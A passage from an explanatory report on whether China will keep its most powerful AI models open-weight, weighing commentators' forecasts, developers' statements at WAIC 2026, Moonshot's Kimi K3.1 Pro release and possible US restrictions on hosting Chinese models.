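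### Whether China will keep its best models open

The government could later stop granting the licence automatically. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute goes further, writing in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay free to download.

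Chinese developers seemed less worried, at least in July. At that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, the leaders of Chinese AI companies reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The Asia Society doubts this will last. The leaders also had little reason to complain about the government in public, so their answer is weak evidence.

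There is also a security argument for staying open. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* points out that banks, government offices and armed forces that hold a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and that no foreign supplier can cut them off. This explains why China's government would want its own institutions to have the weights, but not why it would want them published, since a developer can give them to a Chinese ministry privately.

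The best evidence so far is that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after the draft proposal came out, and People's Daily opened an article with the news. If K3.1 Pro is the world's largest open model, it has more parameters than K3 and is well above the 2-trillion threshold, so the proposal had not yet stopped the release of a model it would restrict. Fedasiuk's forecast could still be right, because it is about where policy is heading.

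The US government could also limit the deployment of Chinese models. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration has considered trade restrictions on Moonshot and an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would take business away from American hosting companies, but it might cost Moonshot little at first, because many of those hosts pay nothing to the developers whose open models they run.
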